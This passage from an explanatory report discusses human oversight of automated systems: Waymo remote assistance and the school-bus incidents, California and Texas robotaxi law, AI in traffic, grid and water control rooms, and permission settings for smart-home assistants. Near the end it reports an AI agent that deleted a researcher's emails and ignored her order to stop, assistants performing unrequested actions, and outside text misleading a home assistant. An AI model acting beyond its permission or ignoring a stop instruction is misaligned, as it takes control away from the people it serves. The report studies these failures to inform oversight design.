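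A mobile network failure, like a blackout, could stop a whole fleet. Waymo's vehicles look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. This is sensible for one car, but if the network failed, hundreds might look for a place at once.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, but not because of a surge. Drivers there must normally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall was a software update for 3,067 vehicles.

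The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the next case, which happened on 12 January 2026 and involved a person. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

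The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". After another car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

The software had worked correctly until it received the answer. The companies assure the public that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this one followed it. The software was apparently uncertain about the bus itself, and no cyclist or pedestrian was in the way to trigger the final check.

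The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The agent may have had a poor view, answered too quickly or been misled by the other cars that kept going. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to automation. But a weakness in Waymo's procedure could lead to the same mistake wherever its cars meet a school bus, while each of those drivers was responsible for only one car.

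One remedy would be to treat a "no" more cautiously than a "yes", because a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" delays the passenger by a minute or so. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "no", or have the car wait until the bus retracts its stop arms. The time test supports this, because a stopped car can wait for a second opinion.

The problem continued after the recall. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March, when a bus had stopped for pupils. A low average crash rate is little reassurance here, because most of these errors will never cause a crash but any that does could be fatal.

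### Emergency crews and the July 2026 warning

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about what he called a clear pattern of interference with first responders. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failures a "functional insufficiency".

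That phrase is a technical term in ISO 21448 for a system that works as designed but cannot cope with the situation. A developer that accepts this description should treat fire scenes as a known hazard and test for them before release, instead of correcting the software after each incident.

Morrison promised meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions, and said that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against those that did not deal with serious safety concerns. He noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines or jail. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) observes that it is unclear how the agency would punish a company for doing the same. The letter sets no measurable target, such as a time limit for clearing the way for an ambulance.

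Remote assistance can do little about such failures if the vehicle must first request help, because a car that does not recognise a fire scene will not send a request. Emergency crews therefore need their own way to contact the company, and someone there who can act.

### What California's SB 1246 requires

A California rule that took effect in July 2026, after the San Francisco blackout, requires companies to keep an emergency hotline and answer it within 30 seconds. Within two minutes of a message from emergency officials, a company must also direct its vehicles to leave or avoid an area. But Conklin (2026) argues on behalf of California's cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, that companies did not have to send anyone to the scene.

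Senate Bill 1246, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, will change that from 1 July 2028. The text of the law, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), has five main parts:

- Local technicians: a company must send a technician immediately after a crash or obstruction that needs one, or when emergency officials ask. The technician must be able to drive or tow the vehicle away.
- Remote drivers: anyone who drives a vehicle remotely must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
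- System-wide failures: if a shared fault may stop many vehicles and create a hazard or delay emergency crews, the company must immediately notify the local authorities and give the vehicles' locations.
- Capacity: a company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that its own planning identifies, and enough staff to respond immediately.
- Penalties: a city or county can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to meet the duties on technicians and notification. It can also seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

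The licence rule covers people who steer, brake or accelerate a vehicle in real time. It does not cover remote assistants, whom the law defines separately, so Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines. The law's opening findings state that anyone "providing remote input" must be in the United States, but the binding section is narrower.

The 30-minute limit also has a weakness, because the clock starts when an official requests a technician. If a dispatcher is on hold for 53 minutes, a company might argue that nobody had made a request yet. A court should reject that argument, because otherwise the company would benefit from failing to answer its hotline. The state could prevent the dispute by starting the clock when the call begins.

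It is also unclear whether a repeat of the San Francisco blackout would count as a system-wide failure. Under the law, such a failure must arise from shared software, communications, navigation or operations. A power cut is none of these, but an overloaded pool of remote agents seems to be a shared operational system, so a cautious company would notify the city.

The duty to send someone immediately may matter more than the larger fine, because half an hour is a long time for an ambulance to wait. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles must publish guidelines on reasonable arrival times by July 2028. The guidelines will have to reflect distance and traffic, since a technician may be held up by the same congestion as the robotaxis.

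Companies must give the department quarterly records of technicians' response times and of how they handled emergencies, and the department will publish a summary for each company. The law does not require companies to report how often vehicles ask for remote assistance or how often agents give wrong answers.

### How Texas differs

In Texas, a 2017 state law prevents cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin could not adopt its own version of SB 1246. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires a company to get state authorisation to run commercial vehicles without a human driver. The company must certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also give the authorities a plan explaining how first responders can contact its support staff and move a vehicle.

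The state can suspend or revoke the authorisation if a company's vehicles endanger the public. This penalty is much heavier than a $10,000 fine, so the state may hesitate to use it over one blocked ambulance. California's fines suit smaller failures, and the city that suffered the obstruction can seek them without waiting for the state to act.

The Texas law doesn't set a deadline for a technician to arrive or require remote drivers to live in the United States. Its plans for first responders should still help a police officer who finds a robotaxi blocking a road, if someone has read them before the emergency.

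### Whether remote staff need tighter limits

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues for stricter rules because remote staff influence vehicles on public roads. In its view, these workers should know American traffic law, hold an American licence and work where American security and data rules apply. His office says the senator plans a federal bill covering where staff work, their qualifications, signal delay and reporting.

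The operators reply that assistance is advice, and that the vehicle must drive safely without it. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* makes a related objection to an earlier version of the bill. The think tank objects that the bill imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and assistants though the jobs differ greatly, and it prefers that the state set performance standards.

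The operators have the better argument on signal delay. An extra tenth of a second between Arizona and the Philippines hardly matters when a stopped car needs help with traffic cones. A one-minute wait for a free agent is 600 times as long. Delay would matter a great deal if the agent were driving, so California has good reason to treat remote drivers more strictly.

The Austin case weakens the broader claim that assistance is only advice, because an agent's one-word answer led a car to pass a school bus. It also doesn't support the proposed limits on location, because the agent was in Michigan and the question was about what the bus was doing, not about the law. A rule against overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake, though a clearer image or a second agent might have.

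Fixed staffing ratios also don't adjust to demand. An earlier version of SB 1246 required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, according to GovBuddy's summary of the bill. For 1,000 vehicles, that would mean more than 330 people on duty, well above the average workload of 200 in the blackout example. On a normal day, all but eight or nine of them would have nothing to do at any given moment, and bored staff may oversee less well. The final law dropped the ratio and left each company to estimate its own peak workload.

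That is more flexible, but it lets the company set the standard it will be judged by. Before a fleet launches or expands, a regulator could ask for a drill in which simulated vehicles send the requests expected in a citywide power cut while officials call the hotline. The company would have to show how long the vehicles and the officials waited, and what it would do if the waits were longer than it had planned for.

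Regulators should also collect the figures that every company withheld from Senator Markey. The most useful are the number of requests per thousand miles, how often an answer changed what the vehicle did, how often the answer was wrong, and how long the slowest 1% of requests took. The companies regard these figures as trade secrets, and some of the detail may well help competitors. A regulator could receive the data in confidence and publish a few comparable totals. A city would learn far more from those totals than from the addresses on the agents' driving licences.

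## Overseeing AI in traffic, power and water control rooms

Control-room operators, like the agents who help robotaxis, supervise equipment from a distance. But an agent usually deals with one stopped vehicle at a time, while an operator may be responsible for hundreds of traffic signals, pumps or power lines. This equipment is connected, so a change that clears a traffic queue in one street can create one in the next.

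### Where AI enters a control room

Much of the work is automatic. Sensors measure traffic, water pressure or electric current, and on-site computers called local controllers respond by fixed rules, for example by starting a pump when a tank runs low. Central software gathers the readings, displays them on maps and diagrams, and raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. Engineers call this equipment operational technology because it controls physical processes. The operator works out what the alarms mean, then sends a command or phones a crew.

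AI can enter at four points:

| Use of AI | Example | What the operator does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts this evening's demand for water | Plans supply around the forecast | The day is unlike any in the training data |
| Alarm ranking | Lists a burst main above the 30 low-pressure alarms it caused | Investigates from the top of the list | The real cause ranks low |
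| Recommended action | Proposes a new signal plan or a way to reroute power | Accepts, edits or rejects it | The proposal is plausible but wrong |
| Closed-loop control | Changes pump speeds, measures the effect and adjusts again | Sets limits, monitors the results and can switch the system off | Harm builds up before anyone notices |

An operator can reject an AI's bad recommendation before it does any harm, but in closed-loop control the AI carries out its own decisions, so a bad one has already taken effect by the time the operator sees it.

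Alarm ranking helps only if false alarms are rare. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in six allied countries, advises operators to compare how often false alarms and real faults occur. Suppose a water company's software checks 10,000 readings a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, or ten a day. If a real fault occurs every ten days, staff will see 100 false alarms for each real one, even if the software never misses a fault.

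### How a traffic signal stays safe

When a tool recommends eight more seconds of green for a main road, the recommendation passes through several layers before it affects a driver:

1. The model proposes a timing plan.
2. A traffic engineer approves, edits or discards it.
3. The controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet, runs the approved plan. It also stores minimum green times and clearance times, which it applies whatever the plan contains.
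4. A conflict monitor, a separate device in the cabinet, checks the electricity supply to the lamps. If two conflicting movements have a green light, it overrides the controller and forces the junction into a safe state.

Clearance times give people already in the junction time to leave or stop. American engineers commonly calculate the yellow light like this:

yellow time = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)

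At 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction time and gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, the yellow light needs to last about 3.3 seconds. A car that enters just as the yellow ends needs another 1.8 seconds to clear a junction 20 metres wide, so every signal stays red for about that long.

American rules normally base pedestrian crossing times on a walking speed of 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) a second, which gives 13 seconds for a road 14 metres wide. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second needs 17.5 seconds. Whoever sets the minimum crossing time should choose a walking speed that allows for slower pedestrians.

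The conflict monitor acts without human approval. NEMA TS 2, an American equipment standard, requires it to respond once a conflict has lasted 450 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres. In the United States, the signals then usually flash red, so that drivers stop and take turns, until a technician deals with the fault.

The monitor is reliable partly because it is simple. It contains little more than a list of pairs of green signals that must never appear together. A monitor with 16 channels has only 120 possible pairs, so a technician can test every one. Nobody could test a traffic model against every possible traffic pattern.

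### Google's Green Light, an AI that proposes

Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to model traffic at a junction and recommend changes to its signal plan. According to Google (2025), the system was live in 18 cities and had expanded to 114 junctions in Boston. City engineers decide whether to adopt a recommendation and can put it into effect in as little as five minutes, though checking its effect on side streets may take much longer.

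Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* gives early figures suggesting the project could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions by up to 10%. These are best-case figures, and when the project had 12 test cities, Popular Science noted that Google had not published official numbers.

The City of Boston has reported that delay fell by 21% and unnecessary stops by 33% at one junction in the North End, and by 24% and 34% at another in Charlestown. The city estimates that each recommendation saves an average of nearly 4,000 gallons of fuel a year.

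Boston has less reason than Google to exaggerate, but the city describes the Charlestown junction as one of its best results, so a typical junction probably gained less. Some of the gain may have come from updating an old signal timing plan, which an engineer could have done without AI. A city could measure how much the AI adds by having engineers retime a similar set of junctions by hand and comparing the results.

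The driving data also provide little information about pedestrians. Longer waits at the kerb would not show up in the fuel estimate or the count of stops, so the engineer should check pedestrian waiting times separately.

### Surtrac, an AI that acts

Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, changes traffic signals itself. In a 2012 pilot, it ran the signals at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district. The computer at each junction detects approaching vehicles, groups those travelling close together, and calculates the sequence of green lights that would minimise total delay. It sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way and recalculates about once a second.

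Stephen Smith, who led the project, and his colleagues drove set routes through the area before and after the change. They reported that travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%. The developers were judging their own system, and the gain depended on how good the previous timings were.

Nine junctions that recalculate every second produce 540 decisions a minute, too many for an engineer to approve individually. People can instead set limits such as the longest acceptable wait, review the results each week, and return a junction to a fixed plan if something looks wrong. Surtrac can extend or end a green light, but the ordinary controller still applies its minimum green times and clearance times, and the conflict monitor still checks the lamps.

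### What a simple safeguard can and cannot do

The general principle is to have a simpler, independent system enforce limits on a complicated one. Independence matters as much as simplicity. The conflict monitor checks the electricity supply to the lamps because, if it relied on the controller's own record of which lamps were on, a single software fault could cause errors in both.

A water network can apply the same principle. If a valve closes too quickly, the moving water stops abruptly and sends a pressure wave down the pipe, an effect known as water hammer. The rise in pressure is roughly:

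pressure rise = density of water × speed of the wave × change in the water's speed

Closing a valve suddenly sends a pressure wave through the pipe, at about 1,000 metres a second in steel. Suddenly stopping water that was flowing at 1 metre a second therefore adds about 10 bar, enough to burst a weak main, before an operator could read an alarm. A valve motor that physically cannot turn too fast prevents this, whatever command the AI sends.

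Such safeguards stop only the hazards that their designers listed. If an adaptive system leaves a side street on red for four minutes, no green signals conflict, so the monitor does nothing, even though pedestrians may lose patience and cross. Since the hardware already handles conflicting greens, engineers can focus on long waits, delayed ambulances and districts that always seem to get worse service.

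Flashing red, the safe state for traffic signals, carries risks too. At a busy junction it causes queues and confuses some drivers. It also needs electricity, so in a power cut the signals go dark, as they did in San Francisco when robotaxis stalled across the city.

### Grid operators working with AI advice

An overloaded power line heats up and may disconnect, which pushes its load onto neighbouring lines. This overloading, called congestion, can spread until it causes a blackout. Operators can often relieve it by switching equipment at a substation to reroute power.

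TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, has an AI tool called GridOptions that suggests switching actions up to 24 hours ahead. It shows operators several strategies, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Operators have to compare the strategies, which should make it harder to approve the machine's choice without thinking.

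In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied how the tool's eight users, all senior operators, worked with it in the control room. The study was part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI in electricity, rail and air traffic control. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks, including using the tool to find overloaded equipment and compare remedies. No operator failed a task. Four had no difficulty, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

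Three of the eight then used the tool more freely. They rated its workload as minimal and its usability at 91.7 out of 100. Trust among all eight was lower, at 69.2, though moderate trust may be about right for a new tool.

These results show that experienced operators can use the tool, but not that it improves their decisions. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the AI gives poor advice. The lead author also works for TenneT. The three operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the drawing of the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping it saves time when the advice is good, but the drawing may be an operator's last chance to notice bad advice.

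AI4REALNET is preparing broader tests. CORDIS's summary of the project's progress to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures.

### When advice competes with procedures

A larger experiment took place in a simulated chemical plant, whose tanks, pumps and valves pose problems similar to those in a water works. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, gave 92 people, mostly engineering students, an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three equipment failures. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a later paper by the same team, each of the four groups had 23 members:

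| Group | Alarms in order of importance | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

When the alarms were not ranked, people reacted more slowly and opened more screens than they needed. Some followed the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm mattered most.

Reactions to the AI advice were more mixed. Many in the fourth group kept to the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. Several did not immediately notice that the AI had made a suggestion. A utility could avoid many of these problems by linking each piece of advice to the relevant step in the approved procedure, so that operators have only one set of instructions to follow.

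Alarms can also keep people from following instructions. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window on the screen, because both buttons were blue. Professional operators would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they might be more attached to their procedures and less willing to use the AI.

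In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues found that AI support in a simulated control room could improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. But they also reported that operators who depended on the AI's guidance could become less aware of what was happening in the plant. This loss of awareness would matter most when the guidance stopped.

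### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers often automate a task because they consider people slow and unreliable. They then leave people with the parts they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Operators lose skill at tasks that an AI does for them. A crisis is usually harder to handle than ordinary operation, so an operator who has to take over from the AI needs more skill than before. Operators also lose track of the current state of the plant. When the alarms sound, an operator who has spent the morning watching a steady screen must work out which pump has been running hot, something they would already know if they had been adjusting the pumps themselves.

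Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on years of running it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. A utility may therefore see no decline for a decade, then find that its last experienced operators have retired. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. That spending is hard to justify when a utility bought the system to save on staff.

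Mancuso et al. (2025) describe the same trade-off in current systems, where more automation reduces workload but can leave operators disengaged. Some direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

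### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is unsafe. A 2014 aviation study helps to show what they should practise. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly sound, even among those who rarely practised it. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position and recognising that an instrument had failed.

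This suggests that practising diagnosis matters more in a control room than practising the controls. A grid operator could work out a remedy for congestion before looking at the AI's suggestions. A traffic engineer could retime one junction a month by hand and compare the result with the tool's plan. Either exercise would also show where the tool does badly.

Drills can cover failures too dangerous to create on the live system. In Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, a presentation from a US national laboratory, researchers describe a 12-hour course in which grid operators handle simulated emergencies. They record which displays an operator opens after a fault and compare these with an ideal list:

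score = correct displays opened ÷ (correct displays opened + unnecessary displays + missed displays)

An operator who opens four of the five correct displays and two unnecessary ones scores 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 1), or 57%. A manager could repeat the drill every six months to see whether the score falls. The presentation does not show that the training helps operators in real emergencies, and there seems to be little direct evidence on this. Drills also cover only the failures a trainer has thought of, which is why Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies as well.

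A staged handover reduces how much an operator must take on at once. If an adaptive traffic system fails, the junctions can return to fixed plans that need no attention, and the operator can then adjust the worst ones one by one. The argument for this approach is based more on reasoning than on trials, but it fits Bainbridge's point that people need time to understand what the plant is doing.

Introducing the AI in stages makes sense for the same reason. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026) proposes three stages, with criteria for moving from one to the next: specifying requirements, developing the system offline, and running it online under supervision. The operator should also decide in advance what would send the system back a stage, as with a driverless shuttle.

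### What the cyber agencies ask of operators

The agencies behind the 2025 guidance want the organisations that run infrastructure to decide first whether they need AI at all, since an established technology may do the job with less complexity. If they go ahead, CISA and its partners ask them, among other things, to:

- keep an inventory of AI components and of anything that depends on them, and log what goes in and comes out
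- test the AI away from the live system first
- set thresholds at which the process returns to conventional automation or manual control
- train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of a machine
- send data out to the AI where possible, instead of giving it a permanent connection into the control network
- require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator disable certain features

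A separate sensor matters because an AI and its operator often rely on the same readings. If a faulty gauge shows a full tank, the AI will recommend stopping the pump, and the recommendation will look right to an operator who sees the same reading.

The agencies are especially wary of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can produce convincing but false information. They say these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Using a chatbot to summarise maintenance records for an engineer is much less worrying than using one to control when a valve opens.

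All of this is voluntary, unlike the duties the AI Act will impose on safety components listed in Annex III, but a city can require it in its contracts.

### Where human approval is too slow

CISA and its partners also tell operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. That risk justifies caution, but it also limits how much a human in the loop can help, because operators cannot approve the response to a problem they don't yet know about.

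The time test gives different answers for different events on a grid. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed TenneT operators and found that as an event approaches, forecasts become more certain but time pressure increases. The last three rows of this table follow their account:

| Situation on the grid | Time to respond | What people can do |
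|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a line | About a tenth of a second | Set the protective equipment beforehand and study its record afterwards |
| Sudden outage that overloads other lines | Minutes | Tell the AI which region to examine, then choose a plan |
| Congestion forecast for later today | Hours | Prepare several plans that suit different outcomes |
| Possible congestion tomorrow | A day | Compare forecasts, and perhaps wait before committing |

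Conventional equipment has disconnected short circuits without human approval for generations. Engineers accept this because the equipment follows simple, well-tested rules, so strictly requiring human approval makes more sense for AI than for automation in general.

After a sudden outage, the human operator is the slowest part of the process. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that produces recommendations in under three seconds and leaves the final decision to the operator. The operator can usually take a few minutes to decide, because an overloaded line takes time to heat up. Letting the AI act at once would save those minutes but remove the only check on a bad recommendation.

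When waiting minutes for approval would take too long, people can give it in advance. The agencies suggest that safety thresholds or readings from other sensors trigger human intervention, which lets the AI act alone while conditions stay within limits. Koster and colleagues propose a design for congestion expected later in the day, in which an operator adopts a set of plans hours ahead and the software alerts her if new forecasts exceed the plans' limits. They have not yet tested it in operation.

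An approval given in advance can go out of date. An operator might approve a plan in the morning that relies on a power line, and a repair crew might disconnect that line at noon. Each approval should therefore have an expiry time and list the equipment it relies on, so that the software withdraws the plan and alerts the operator as soon as any of that equipment goes out of service.

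## Keeping residents in control of an automated home

Residents oversee an automated home without the trained, round-the-clock operators that a control room has, and they are out or asleep for much of the day. Nobody has to train them, because the AI Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. The home may also include people who never chose the system, such as children, guests, lodgers or a reluctant partner.

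Most mistakes in an automated home are trivial, like a lamp that comes on in the wrong room, but a few are serious, like a door that unlocks at night or a heater that runs unattended. Residents can't watch for all of them, so they need to decide in advance what the system may do on its own.

### From a request to a lock

Suppose someone says "good night, secure the front door". The request reaches the lock in several steps:

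1. A smart speaker records the words, and software turns them into text.
2. A language model receives the text with a list of the home's devices and their current states.
3. The model chooses a device and a command.
4. A hub, the small computer that connects the devices, checks that the command is valid and that the household allows it.
5. The lock's motor turns the bolt, and a sensor reports the bolt's position.

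A sensor can also start the process. The model may turn on a heater after a low temperature reading, or start a camera after movement in the garden. The model often runs on a company's servers rather than in the house.

A language model can go wrong at the third step in ways that a light switch can't. In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) gave the good-night request to three models small enough to run at home. The largest unlocked the door before locking it, and the other two wrote commands that the lock could not use.

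Trail, their alternative, makes a model choose from lists: first a room, then a device in that room, then something the device can do. It multiplies the model's confidence in the three choices and refuses the request if the result is too low. For example, confidence of 95%, 95% and 90% gives about 81%. In a test with altered homes and device descriptions, Trail got 85.3% of requests right, compared with 69.8% for a model trained to write commands directly, but Trail still got about one request in seven wrong.

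Text from outside sources can also mislead an assistant into doing something the household does not want. Residents should therefore be able to cut off its access to devices immediately. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a design that lets them do this.

### How often home assistants get it wrong

Two large tests in simulated homes had similar results. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 tasks. *SMH-Bench* (2026), whose authors include staff of the appliance maker Midea, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks. The table shows how often the best overall model in each test succeeded. The tasks differed, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

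| Request | GPT-5.1 in SimuHome | Gemini 3.1 Pro in SMH-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| A direct command, such as setting a fan's speed | 86% | 94% |
| A hint, such as "it feels sticky in here" | 80% | 92% |
| A schedule or automatic rule | 56–72% | 64% |

Schedules are harder partly because the model gets no feedback on whether the scheduled commands worked. If a direct command fails, the device returns an error and the model can try again. In SimuHome, as on many real platforms, the system confirms that it has saved a schedule but does not report to the model if a command later fails. When Seo and colleagues had the system report these failures immediately, the model they tested recovered in 55% to 67% of cases.

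A resident who asks the assistant to lock the door at eleven may be asleep when the command fails. The assistant should therefore report what the bolt's sensor shows, not just that it scheduled the command.

Models also make more errors in larger homes. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received a summary of the whole home, its success rate fell from 95.3% in simple homes to 83.8% in one with 135 devices. Speed is another problem. GPT-5.1 took an average of 79 seconds to carry out a direct command in SimuHome, which is a long wait for a resident who wants a light on.

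Assistants may also do more than the resident asked. *AdaHome* (2026) compared its own assistant with one called Harmony, which activated at least one extra device in 37.8% of cases when it ran on a small model.

Language models seem even less reliable at detecting problems in the home. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on snapshots of a home's devices. Half of the snapshots contained a fault or hazard, such as a door left unlocked while everyone was out. GPT-5 missed 31% of the problems and raised a false alarm on 5.5% of the normal snapshots. At that rate, checking a home every hour would produce more than one false alarm a day. GPT-5 did worse on sequences of events, missing 51% of the problems and raising false alarms on 22% of the normal sequences. A smoke alarm should therefore sound without waiting for a language model to confirm the danger.

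Results depend heavily on how the test is set up. In *HomeBench*, a 2025 test by Li, Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o never fully succeeded on requests made up of several impossible commands, but it succeeded 62% of the time after seeing four worked examples. Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests and may do better. But none of the simulated homes included a loud television or a child shouting at the speaker, and such noise could make results worse in real homes.

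### Giving each action a setting

A household can limit the damage from these errors by giving every action one of four settings. The settings should apply to actions rather than devices, because locking a door and unlocking it carry very different risks.

| Setting | When it suits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Act | An error does almost no harm and is easy to reverse | Switch on a lamp; answer a question about humidity |
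| Act and report | An error is minor, but someone should know | Lower the heating when everyone is out; lock the door at night |
| Ask first | An error could be serious or hard to reverse, and a resident can judge the request | Unlock the door; turn on the oven; share a camera's picture |
| Never act | An error could be disastrous, or the household has no need for the action | Silence a carbon monoxide alarm; switch off medical equipment; record in a bedroom |

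*A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) proposes a similar scale, with queries and lights at the bottom and door locks near the top. It also describes permissions that expire, which would suit a cleaner who needs the door unlocked on Tuesday mornings.

To choose the settings, a household can work through four steps:

1. List what the assistant can do with each device, including anything it does on a schedule.
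2. Imagine the worst plausible result for the most vulnerable person in the home. A cold bedroom is a nuisance for most adults but dangerous for a newborn.
3. Ask whether someone could put it right in time. A resident can lower a thermostat later, but can't undo a burglary or take back a video that a stranger has seen.
4. Choose a setting, and decide what happens if nobody answers a question.

The last step matters because residents are often asleep or away. If nobody replies, a door should stay locked, while a heater might keep the house just warm enough to stop the pipes freezing. Locks also need a handle that opens them from the inside, whatever the assistant is doing.

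The hub or the device should enforce these settings, because a model may not follow an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an AI agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails and did not stop when she told it to. Similarly, a simple device at a road junction prevents conflicting green lights, whatever the traffic model outputs.

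### When a question is worth asking

Asking first protects the resident but costs time and attention. A simple rule weighs the two:

ask when chance of error × harm > cost of interrupting

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assistant is wrong to unlock the door, and that a wrong unlocking would cost 500 euros on average. The expected loss is 5 euros. If answering a quick question on the phone is as bad for the resident as losing 20 cents, the assistant should ask. If wrongly switching on a lamp wastes 5 cents, the same 1% chance of error gives an expected loss of only a twentieth of a cent, so the assistant should switch it on without asking.

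The assistant should act alone only if its error rate is below the cost of interrupting the resident divided by the harm from a mistake. For the door, that limit is 0.20 ÷ 500, or 0.04%, which is one error in 2,500. No assistant in the tests above came close to being that reliable. For the lamp, a mistake costs less than asking, so the assistant could act alone even if it were always wrong.

Trail uses a single confidence threshold for all actions, but this calculation suggests that the door should have a much higher threshold than the lamp. The higher threshold would help only if the model's confidence matched its real error rate. A model that is wrong one time in 50 when it predicts with 99.99% confidence would unlock the door far too often.

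The rule also assumes that the person who gets the question will catch the error. If residents catch only a third of wrong requests, asking about the door saves about 1.67 euros rather than 5. Asking is still worthwhile, but an expected loss of 3.33 euros remains each time. A household could reduce that loss by also requiring a code, or by having people use a key.

Besides acting or asking, the system can do nothing, which is sometimes the best option. Waking someone at 3 a.m. costs far more than 20 cents, but that doesn't justify unlocking the door without asking. The rule also doesn't suit disasters, because nobody can sensibly put a price on a child's life and weigh it against an interruption. Actions that could kill therefore belong under "never act".

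### Why more questions can mean less protection

People who face constant prompts tend to stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of people who use AI agents, found that only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. A resident who does the same with a prompt about the front door unintentionally changes the door's setting from "ask first" to "act".

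Yan's experiment suggests that choosing rules in advance is not enough. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, similar to the home settings above.

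The second group saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but allowed more of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it in 133 of 199 cases (67%). The first group approved 40% of such actions. Prompt fatigue can't easily explain the difference, because the group with fewer prompts approved more. Perhaps setting the rules had already made people feel protected, though the experiment did not test this.

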